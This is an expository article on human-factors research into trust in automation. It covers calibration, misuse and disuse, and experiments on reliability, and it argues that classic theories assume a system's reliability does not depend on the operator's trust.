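# The fixed-reliability assumption in theories of trust in automation

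## Trust, reliance and calibration in research on automation

Researchers in human factors, the applied science of how people work with machines, examine trust in automation. They study people who supervise a system that does part of their job, such as a pilot with an autopilot, an operator in a process plant, or a driver in a car that steers itself. The researchers ask whether these people rely on the system when it can do the task and step in when it cannot. The idea of trust in automation goes back to 1975, when Sheridan argued that trust might govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with each other. Most work since then has assumed that the operator's trust does not affect the system's capability, meaning how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions.

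Researchers began studying trust in automation because people who supervise automated systems cannot fully inspect them. In fieldwork published in 1988, Zuboff recorded a boiler operator who had judged the plant by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy once computerisation had put them out of reach. Lee and See (2004) generalise the point in *Trust in Automation*, the review from which later studies take much of their vocabulary. They argue that trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation. This applies to a driver supervising lane-keeping, the function that steers a car between the painted lines. The driver cannot see how the software is processing the road ahead, and can judge it only by a symbol on the dashboard, the feel of the wheel and what the car did on the last bend.

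### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways this supervision goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator leaves the task to a system that cannot do it or stops checking a system that needs checking. Disuse is when the operator neglects a system that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to how it affects the operators.

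The standard example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite-positioning antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, and the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) give a midday departure, which means that wind and sea pushed the ship off its track for more than thirty hours, until it was 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. An expected buoy never appeared, and lookouts reported a flashing red light and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action. After investigating, the US National Transportation Safety Board sent the cruise line a *Safety Recommendation*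 (1997) that lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the causes, along with poor training and poor design.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in which Ford cars struck stationary vehicles at highway speed while the system was steering and controlling speed. David Shepardson reported that three people died and that neither driver tried to brake. Drivers of such cars are supposed to watch the road and detect hazards. Collision Repair Mag quotes the board's finding that the San Antonio crash was due to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, "stemming from overreliance" on the system. The Philadelphia crash is a less clear example, because the NTSB also found that the driver was impaired by alcohol and that the car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit.

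Disuse rarely makes the news because its result is a missed benefit. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators, also from Zuboff's fieldwork, who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as the common cause of disuse. Even a good alarm can lead people to ignore it if real events are rare. Suppose a lane-departure alarm sounds in 99% of real drifts and in 1% of the moments when the car is not drifting, and that one moment in a thousand is a real drift. Out of 100,000 moments, the alarm sounds correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. About ten alarms in eleven are false, so a driver who switches the alarm off is not obviously being unreasonable, even though the 99 real drifts it would have caught will now happen without a warning.

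### Trust and reliance

Trust, in the sense that Lee and See settled on, is the operator's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour: letting the system act, or accepting its output. (Some researchers split the behaviour further. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* keeps "reliance" for not interfering and uses "compliance" for acting on a recommendation or an alarm.)

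Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. The most cited definition at the time, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, made it an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Some authors defined it as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See chose the attitude because they adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Factors other than trust also affect intentions and behaviour. A driver may trust lane-keeping but steer by hand because the next exit is too close to make engaging the system worthwhile. Another may distrust it but leave it on out of exhaustion. A definition of trust as behaviour would classify the first driver as distrustful and the second as trusting.

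Measurements support the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, though some do so more strongly than others. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), trust ratings taken during training correlated at 0.31 with how far participants later relied on the aid's "let pass" signals, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation, and did not correlate with compliance at all. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), Holland, Perry and Neyedli had people judge whether a pattern held more blue or more orange squares, then showed them an automated aid's answer and let them change their own. Over 300 trials the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Stated trust did not change detectably in either group. When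 the aid disagreed with them, people in the first group became slightly more likely over time to switch to its answer, and people in the second slightly less likely. These trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant by itself. Holland and colleagues also suspect that participants lacked the feedback to know how well they themselves were doing. The result is decent evidence that behaviour can change without a change in attitude, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

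Trust and reliance can also rise and fall together. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator whose automation kept the lane and the speed while they watched videos on a tablet. The researchers asked for a trust rating from 1 to 7 eight times per drive, counted how often drivers took back control, and tracked their eyes. On a sunny drive with reliable automation, drivers averaged a trust rating of 5.72 and 1.32 takeovers, and 42% of their gaze was on the video. On a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and money at stake, the figures were 3.77, 3.32 and 27%. Because the second drive changed both the stakes and the car's performance, the comparison cannot show which change the drivers responded to.

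*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat appropriate trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but often measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a model's predictions.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Lee and See draw it as a graph. Capability runs along the horizontal axis and trust up the vertical one, and a diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. A driver above the diagonal trusts the system more than it merits, which is overtrust and tends towards misuse. A driver below it shows distrust, which tends towards disuse. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for calibrating trust in systems built on language models, turns the distance from the diagonal into a running number:

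$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

Here $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust at time $t$, and $M_t$ is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The person counts as well calibrated while the gap between the two stays within a chosen threshold $\tau$ in either direction, and designers can set a smaller $\tau$ where errors are more serious. If trust is 0.9, trustworthiness is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.1, the gap is 0.2 and the person is overtrusting. The subtraction only makes sense if both estimates are on the same scale. Trust is an attitude and has no natural units, so the result depends heavily on how trust is estimated.

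Trust can match a system's average capability and still be wrong in specific conditions. Suppose lane-keeping holds the lane on 95% of dry stretches and 55% of wet ones, and a driver who meets both equally often trusts it at a steady 75%. That trust matches the average but is 20 points too low on dry stretches and 20 points too high on wet ones. It lacks resolution, the degree to which trust distinguishes between levels of capability. On the graph of trust against capability, poor resolution appears as a wide range of capability corresponding to a narrow range of trust. A single rating of overall trust cannot detect this, yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, notes that much of the research still relies on such ratings.

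Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts a system's functions separately. When it is high, a driver's trust in the steering is separate from their trust in the same car's ability to notice a stopped vehicle. When it is low, the driver has a single level of trust in the whole car, and months of smooth steering can raise their confidence in its hazard detection, even though smooth steering is not a test of hazard detection. People are capable of trusting functions separately. In simulated plants, Lee and Moray in 1992 and Muir and Moray in 1996 found that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

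Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. Ebinger and colleagues tested it with a third drive, in which the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after the first failure, whether it came early or late in the drive. In the early-failure group, ratings were already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended and continued to rise for two more ratings. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but this increase subsided less gradually than trust recovered. The car steered normally again as soon as the swerving ended, so trust lagged behind capability. This lag may not be an error, since nobody had told the drivers that the swerving was over.

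### What trust rests on

A driver needs grounds for deciding how much to trust automation. Lee and See, following Lee and Moray, divide these into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, as shown by its record, such as a lane-keeping system's month of motorway driving without drifting. Process is how it works, for instance by using a camera to find the painted lines. Purpose is why its designers built it and for what conditions, perhaps divided highways and not country lanes. The nearest equivalents in research on trust between people are ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is an awkward match for purpose because a lane-keeping system has no intentions towards its driver, and Lee and See attribute the purpose to its designers.

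Each kind of knowledge lets a driver infer something about the others. A driver who knows that the camera needs painted lane markings can expect trouble on a snow-covered road before ever driving on one, but a clean record alone would not suggest the problem. The Royal Majesty's officers had seen the receiver give satisfactory positions but, according to the NTSB, knew little about its ability to fall back on dead reckoning. Trust based on only one kind of knowledge therefore tends to be fragile.

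Muir expected trust in machines to develop in a fixed order, starting with predictability and ending with faith. When she and Moray tested this idea, they found that faith developed early. Their operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before seeing it operate, and Lee and See conclude that trust grows from whatever information is available at the time.

### The loop from display to reliance

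Lee and See assemble these pieces into a closed loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
display --> beliefs --> trust --> intention --> reliance
   ^                                               |
   |                                               v
   +---------- what the automation does <----------+
```

A driver using automated steering illustrates the cycle. A green symbol on the dashboard and the car's steady position in the lane support the belief that the system has detected the lane markings, and this belief raises trust. Trust, together with the driver's workload, self-confidence, sense of risk and the effort of pressing the button, shapes the intention to let the car steer. If there is time to act on that intention, the driver lets go of the wheel. The driver then sees how well the car takes the next bend, and this observation changes the belief.

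Whether people intend to rely on automation depends a good deal on their self-confidence. Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automatic controller. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust in the aid more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one.

The loop can also magnify small differences. Two drivers may start with almost the same trust, but one switches the system on and sees it work, while the other steers by hand and learns nothing about how it would have performed. After a month, their trust may differ widely. The system's capability is the same for both drivers because, in this account, it varies with things such as weather and maintenance but does not depend on the driver's trust.

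### Two things called calibration

The word "calibration" has a second meaning, from the study of probability judgements. Confidence calibration is the match between the probabilities a system reports and how often it is right. It can hold even if no one reads those reports, whereas trust calibration is a relation between a person and a system.

A system's confidence can be well calibrated when a user's trust in it is not, and vice versa. For example, a car's dashboard might show, before each stretch of road, the probability that the car will hold its lane. If the car holds its lane on 90 of 100 stretches marked 90%, its confidence is well calibrated, but a driver who treats 90% as a guarantee and watches a film throughout has badly calibrated trust. If a second car displays 99% for 100 stretches and holds its lane on only 80, its confidence is poorly calibrated, but a driver who has learned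 from experience to read "99%" as 80% has well-calibrated trust.

A confidence display can be well calibrated and still not help a driver decide when to pay attention. If a car holds its lane on every dry stretch of road and on 80% of an equal number of wet stretches, a display that always shows 90% is calibrated. But a driver who looks only at that display cannot tell which kind of road needs more attention.

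Experiments on decision aids suggest that the link between calibration and better decisions is loose. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews one in which people's trust depended more on the model's stated overall accuracy, and on the accuracy they observed themselves, than on the confidence score beside each prediction. In another, from 2020, showing the confidence score helped people match their trust to the model but was not enough to improve their joint decisions. A third, from 2022, found that people's final decisions could become more accurate when the researchers presented the model as more confident than it was.

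## What the classic account assumes about reliability

To say that a driver trusts lane-keeping too much, a researcher needs to know how well lane-keeping works. The classic research assumes that the operator's beliefs and actions do not affect the automation's reliability. Most of it does allow reliability to change for other reasons. Lee and See write at length about automation that gets better and worse, and in the best-known experiments the researchers changed the automation's reliability on purpose.

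### Constant, changing and response-dependent reliability

Let $c_t$ be a system's capability at time $t$, $x_t$ the outside conditions at that time, such as weather, worn parts or a software update, and $r_t$ the operator's response, meaning how they trust, check, accept or reject what the system does. Capability can then behave in three ways:

$$c_t = c \qquad\qquad c_t = c(x_t) \qquad\qquad c_t = c(x_t, r_t)$$

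A system's capability can be constant, change for outside reasons, or be response-dependent. The lane-keeping system, which holds the lane on 95% of dry stretches and 55% of wet ones, is an example of the second case.

Ordinary lane-keeping is not response-dependent, but it could be if the software steered cautiously while the driver kept correcting it and took bends more tightly after an hour without a correction. On dry roads, such a system might hold the lane on 95% of stretches with a driver who corrects it often and on 85% with a driver who never does. If a driver learned that the figure was 95% and stopped correcting the software as a result, the figure would soon fall to 85%.

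A driver's trust can also change how often they see a system succeed, even when its capability stays the same. Suppose lane-keeping works on 95% of motorway stretches and 60% of country-lane stretches, and a driver who has come to trust it on motorways starts using it on country lanes too. If they split their driving equally between the two, they will see it succeed on 77.5% of stretches instead of 95%, although the system is no worse on either kind of road. This is why the definition of capability includes the words "under stated conditions".

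The same words can also describe the imagined software, if the driver's habit of correcting it counts as one more condition. Its capability is then a steady 95% with corrections and a steady 85% without. But this description changes what calibration involves. On Lee and See's graph, a badly calibrated driver can fix the problem by changing their trust, which moves them up or down to the diagonal. If changing their trust also changes the software's capability, they move sideways as well and cannot read the right level of trust off the graph. They would first have to work out whether any level of trust matches the capability it produces.

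### Lee and See on changing capability

Lee and See allow for outside causes of change in the automation's capability, such as bad weather and poor maintenance. They use "temporal specificity" to describe how closely trust follows changes in capability, whether these come from a breakdown or a change of situation. They also distinguish acute failures, after which the automation returns to its earlier capability, for instance after a repair, from chronic failures, which are lasting declines, such as one caused by a software bug. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute failure, but during a chronic one it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

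Their design advice would make little sense if capability were constant. They want displays to show how past performance depended on the situation, and training to cover how the situation changes what the automation can do. They cite Masalonis (2000), who used such training to improve air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids whose reliability varied with the situation. They also criticise most research on reliance and decision making for taking a static approach that ignores the passage of time.

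### The symmetry passage

Lee and See exclude the possibility that a machine's capability changes in response to being trusted when they discuss how trust in machines differs from trust in people. Trust between people is often part of an exchange in which each person is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust. People may act in a trustworthy way to get a favourable response, and they adjust their behaviour to how others see them. A junior colleague whose manager hands over a difficult job may work harder to deserve that trust, or may slacken once nobody is checking. Lee and See write: "There is no such symmetry in the trust between people and machines." They give this as one reason for caution in applying findings about human trust to automation.

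Taken alone, the passage does not rule out a machine that responds to the operator's trust. Lee and See deny that the machine is aware of that trust, but it can respond without being aware. The imagined steering software does so using only a count of the driver's corrections.

Their model as a whole provides better evidence. In it, outside factors such as weather affect the automation's capability, but trust is not among those factors. Their loop does lead from reliance back to the automation, but they explain this link by saying that relying on automation gives operators a chance to observe how it works. Their explanation does not include trust making the automation work better or worse. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) likewise call reliability "a property of the automation"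 and trust a property of the human.

Other researchers shared this one-sided view, which Lee later revised with Chiou. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes trust as a one-way relationship between a human user and an "artificially intelligent agent", a broad term for automatic systems. Trust leads the user to give commands, which lead the machine to act or to give "assurances", meaning any of its properties or behaviours that affect the user's trust.

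Israelsen's main example does not fit easily with the one-way picture. An unmanned ground vehicle must leave a road network before a pursuer catches it. An operator can question the vehicle, give it information and advice, and make its decisions more aggressive or more conservative. An operator with little trust in the vehicle may choose the conservative setting, which could change its chance of escape. One can treat the setting as a stated condition, like the difference between motorways and country lanes. Advice is harder to treat this way, because the vehicle's success may depend on how much the operator chooses to tell it.

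### Four premises

Calibrating trust by watching a system requires more than an independent capability. Lee and See do not set out the requirements as a list, but their account of how trust develops depends on four premises:

1. The system's capability does not depend on the operator's trust.
2. What the operator sees is a fair sample of that capability.
3. The display follows a rule that does not depend on the operator.
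4. The standard of success stays the same while the operator is learning.

Lee and See themselves question whether operators see a fair sample of the automation's performance, since some automation can be observed only while the operator is relying on it. But a small sample can still be fair. A driver who glances up from a phone at random moments sees less of the steering than an attentive driver does, but should see about the same proportion of good steering. A driver who looks up only when the car jolts will think the steering is much worse than it is.

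The premise about the display allows it to be inaccurate, as long as the distortion is fixed. A driver can learn to read a dashboard's "99%" as 80% if the error is always the same. In a 1996 experiment that Lee and See describe, Montgomery and Sorkin used brightness to show how reliable different sources of information were, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. They could do so because a given brightness kept its meaning. If a dashboard raised its figure whenever the driver reached for the wheel, 99% would indicate a different reliability for a nervous driver than for a relaxed one, and experience with the display would be a poorer guide to reading it.

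Researchers normally fix the standard of success before an experiment begins, so it is easy to overlook. A simulated pump, for example, either responds accurately or fails to. Lee and See define trust by whether the automation will help achieve the operator's goals, and outside the laboratory those goals can change with use, which changes the standard too. A driver might at first want the quickest route but, after a year with a route planner, count almost any route it proposes as good. The planner has then improved by the driver's standard, even though its routes have not changed.

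### Who set the reliability in the experiments

The experiments are a practical test of the first premise. If the researchers allowed capability to depend on trust, participants with different levels of trust should have faced machines that differed in reliability.

In the pasteurisation experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, participants ran a simulated plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each one by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump was working and dropped sharply after the faults. Lee and Moray then modelled trust as a function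 of three things:

$$T_t = f(T_{t-1}, P_t, F_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is trust on trial $t$, $P_t$ is the plant's output and $F_t$ records whether a pump fault occurred. Participants could affect the output by running the plant well or badly, but not the faults, which the experimenters scheduled. The fault on trial 26 occurred whether a participant rated their trust at 2 or at 9.

Further experiments with the plant varied the faults but kept this arrangement. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four, with both transient and continuous faults. In the second, a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how participants used the three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published this result in 1994. The third experiment gave similar results under different fault conditions. In the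 fourth, participants checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so trust affected what they saw of the plant but not how reliable the controllers were.

The plant's final state did depend on the participant. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes disturbances that interfered with manual control. Very few participants switched to the automatic controller, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. In the terms of the classic research, this is a difference in reliance. The joint performance of the person and machine varies with trust, but the performance of each automatic controller does not.

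Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied changes in reliability in an experiment. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes the procedure. Twenty-four adults used a computer flight simulation, tracking a target with a joystick and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected the ones it detected, and the participants had to catch the rest. They knew that the automation was not completely reliable.

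| Condition | Automation's reliability | Malfunctions it missed per block | Missed over ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 of 16 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 of 16 | 70 |
| Variable | Alternated between the two | 2 or 7 of 16 | 45 on average |

The constant condition's two halves together also average 45 missed malfunctions, so the number of failures cannot explain any difference between constant and variable reliability. After the tenth block, the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

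In the first block the two conditions did not differ significantly. In each of the eleven that followed, participants with variable automation caught a significantly larger share of the failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate with constant automation stayed low. Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted this, on the theory that people using automation that never changes settle on a view of it too early and stop examining it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal article that followed, covers 40 participants in two experiments. It also places an important limit on the finding, because participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

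These researchers' main finding is that people monitor a machine better when its reliability varies, so they clearly did not believe that reliability had to be constant. But the changes in reliability followed a script. If neither the automation nor the participant caught a malfunction, the program cleared it after ten seconds. Participants faced the same sequence of failures whether they ignored the gauges or watched them closely.

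Moray disputed the claim that these participants were complacent. Kelly and colleagues report that his 1999 reanalysis suggests they were probably monitoring optimally. It is rational to look less often at a system that rarely fails, and even the best schedule of glances will miss some faults, so researchers would need to measure how often people look before calling them complacent. One result is evidence against this reading, though weak because the experiment had only 24 participants. Participants whose automation missed 7 of 16 malfunctions had far more reason to look than those whose automation missed 2, yet the two groups' detection did not differ significantly. Both sides assume that a gauge goes wrong equally often however often anyone looks at it, which makes an optimal rate of looking easy to define.

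Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan came closest to testing symmetry itself in *The dynamics of trust* (2000). Participants also ran a simulated process plant, and could hand over control of a pump. In one condition they could hand it to an automatic controller, and in another to someone they took to be a fellow operator, who was really the same automatic controller. The link between trust and delegation had the same form in both conditions but was weaker with the supposed human. In the second experiment, participants who thought they seemed less trustworthy to the supposed human were more likely to hand over the pump. These beliefs made no such difference with the automation.

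Lee and See cite this experiment directly after the sentence about symmetry, and it supports their claim that people respond differently to machines and to colleagues. The cause may be something other than symmetry, however. Lewandowsky and his co-authors suggest that operators feel ultimately responsible when they work with automation but see responsibility as shared when they work with a person. The experiment provides no evidence about partners that really do respond, because it did not include one. The "colleague" was a controller that participants had only been led to imagine watching them. Machines of the time did not adjust to how people saw them, and the researchers took this as given rather than testing it.

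Later researchers have continued to assign reliability in advance. Yang and colleagues gave each of 75 people a memory aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On each of 40 trials, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, read the aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The same error could therefore lower trust by more or less depending on what the participant did with the advice, but the aid's reliability stayed at the level the researchers had assigned.

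### Near-exceptions in the classic work

Some of this literature involves machines that depend on people. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs. Participants still had more confidence in themselves. The automation was not fully independent of the participants, since its capability came from them, but their trust in it did not affect how well it worked.

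Adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as demands change, comes closer to a system whose reliability depends on its operator. Parasuraman and colleagues mention a version in which performance determines when tasks move, so by 1992 researchers were already considering systems that react to operators. In such a system, the operator's behaviour can change who does a task, but does not necessarily change how well the automation does its share. The version they tested did not react to the operator, because participants worked through fixed ten-minute blocks of manual control, automation and manual control again.

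The closest example of a responsive machine in Lee and See's review is the computer player in a neuroscience study by Rilling and colleagues (2002). Participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One brain region that was active after people cooperated with each other was also active when they played a computer that responded cooperatively to their moves. A second region was active only with human partners. Lee and See use the study as evidence about the role of emotion in cooperation, and do not discuss what calibrated trust would mean for someone playing that computer.

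Lee and See also consider deception. Under purpose, the part of trust that rests on why a system exists, they include whether the trustee has a motive to lie, an idea from a 1953 book by Hovland, Janis and Kelley. This counts strongly in the review's favour, because a liar may well choose what to say by watching how the listener reacts. But Lee and See attribute a system's purpose to its designers, and they treat that purpose as a settled fact about the system that an operator can learn.

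Bisantz and Seong (2001) found that failures affect trust differently when people attribute them to deliberate sabotage than when they attribute them to faulty hardware or software. Lee and See conclude that for some systems it may help to distinguish enemy action from undirected disturbances. A saboteur might wait to interfere until the crew had stopped checking the system. The system's reliability would then depend on the crew's trust, because the saboteur would be responding to that trust. Lee and See do not make this point, and treat sabotage as part of the environment, alongside other outside influences on performance.

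Lee and See point out that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, Fogg and colleagues (2001) found that a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a listed address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Display designers could exploit this, and Lee and See's first design recommendation is to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. But every reader sees the same photograph, so it can mislead people without breaking the premise that the display follows a rule independent of the person looking at it.

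For much of the automation these researchers had in mind, reliability is in fact independent of the operator. A lane-keeping system fails on faded markings whatever the driver believes. A wary driver will take the wheel sooner and may prevent a crash, while a trusting one may use the system on roads where the paint has nearly worn away, but neither changes how well the camera detects a faint line. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's officers trusted their navigation system and so missed a fault for more than thirty hours, but their trust played no part in the antenna cable coming loose.

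## How operators learn a reliability that does not depend on them

If a lane-keeping system works equally well whatever the driver thinks of it, the driver can learn how reliable it is by watching. They start with some expectation, perhaps from the brochure or their last car, and raise or lower it after each bend depending on whether the system held the lane. Their opinion does not change the system, so over enough similar bends the share of successes should settle near the system's true reliability. Whether their trust settles there too depends on how they weigh what they see and on which bends they watch.

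### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn this process into a formula. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the evidence in the system's favour and $\beta$ the evidence against it. Each success adds a weight $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a weight $w^f$ to $\beta$. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution. After $n^s$ successes and $n^f$ failures, it is:

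$$\hat{t} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{\alpha_0 + n^s w^s}{\alpha_0 + n^s w^s + \beta_0 + n^f w^f}$$

The starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ and the two weights differ from person to person.

Suppose a driver starts at (1, 1), a trust of 0.5, and gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 2. The system holds the lane on 80% of bends. After eight successes and two failures, $\alpha$ is 9 and $\beta$ is 5, so trust is 9/14, or about 0.64. A driver who gave both outcomes a weight of 1 would be at 9/12, or 0.75.

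With more experience the second driver will approach 0.80, but the first will not. If $r$ is the true reliability, trust approaches

$$\frac{r w^s}{r w^s + (1-r) w^f}$$

which for the first driver is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. This driver sees every bend, and the system never changes, yet their trust stays 13 points too low. Steady reliability therefore does not guarantee calibrated trust. The driver can still tell a better system from a worse one, since a 90% system would bring their trust to about 0.82.

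One could defend giving failures more weight because trust, as Lee and See define it, concerns situations in which the person could be harmed, and a missed bend may do more harm than a correctly handled bend does good. But a trust of 0.67 would then reflect both how often the system works and how much its failures matter, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.80 would not simply be an error in judging reliability.

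Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. The comparison was not quite even, because Guo and Yang limited all three models to the drones' performance, and Optimo's designers had meant it to use the operator's behaviour as well.

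For most participants, the failure weight was the larger of the two. The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust fluctuated in ways it could not predict, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang call these groups "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

They list constant ability as a limitation of the model, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. The model never forgets, so old evidence counts as much as new. After 100 bends at 80%, the driver in the example is at (81, 41), or 0.66. If the system then deteriorates to 50%, twenty more bends bring trust down only to 0.60, although the long-run value for a 50% system is 0.33. Real operators also carry early impressions forward. Lee and See cite a 1998 experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which automation that started out unreliable and then improved continued to suffer from its poor start. (Researchers have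 since used the same Beta model in robots that plan around a person's trust.)

### How trust moves from trial to trial

The memory-aid experiment by Yang and colleagues gives the size of each step. Participants marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The average change depended on whether the aid was right and on what the participant had answered before and after its advice:

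| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose most when the aid's advice led someone to correct a mistake and fell most when it led them to abandon a correct answer. Two people could therefore receive the same advice from the same aid and come to trust it differently because one had a better memory.

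Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more strongly than successes. The sizes of the changes in trust are weak evidence for this on their own, because someone who weighted both equally would also show larger drops than rises. If trust stands at 75 out of 100 and each outcome moves it the same fraction of the way toward its limit, a failure lowers it three times as much as a success raises it. In the two comparisons where only the aid's correctness differed, the drops were 2.6 and 3.1 times the rises, which is about what equal weighting would produce.

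The final trust ratings are better evidence. After the last trial, trust averaged 56.6 for the 70% aid, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid, all below the aids' true reliability. Under the long-run formula, these averages imply that a failure weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This estimate is rough because forty trials are too few to count as the long run, and because participants marked their trust on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely" rather than estimating a probability.

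Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, did ask for one. They had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. A scripted AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on the three tasks. On each trial participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and stated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers compared each change of belief with the step that an ideal learner would take:

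$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right on trial $t$ and 0 if it was wrong, and $m_{t-1}$ is the ideal learner's belief before that trial. The term $n_0$ is the number of earlier observations the person's initial belief is worth. The researchers estimated it by asking people what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. This update rule is the Beta model with equal weights. Someone whose initial belief of 60% is worth ten observations should raise that belief by 0.4/11, or 3.6 percentage points, after a first success. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the ideal learner.

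The average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that the stated belief did not change in 67% of them. When it did change, the steps were close to the ideal size. The researchers do not conclude that people are near-perfect learners who sometimes fail to learn, because looking only at beliefs that changed inevitably makes the steps look bigger. The stated numbers may also miss small changes of mind, since a person who answers in round numbers cannot report a shift of 3.6 points.

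Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity. A person whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher, although the AI's performance on grammar did not predict its performance on pictures.

### Seeing only what one relies on

Biswas and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer even when they had chosen to work alone. Outside the laboratory, whether operators can observe automation without relying on it depends on the kind of automation. Lee and See point out that an operator can watch a system that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but can see how well a pump controller works only while it controls the pump. Operators who distrust the controller and switch to manual control lose the evidence that could change their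 minds. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust did not fully recover in the pasteurisation plant after the automation improved.

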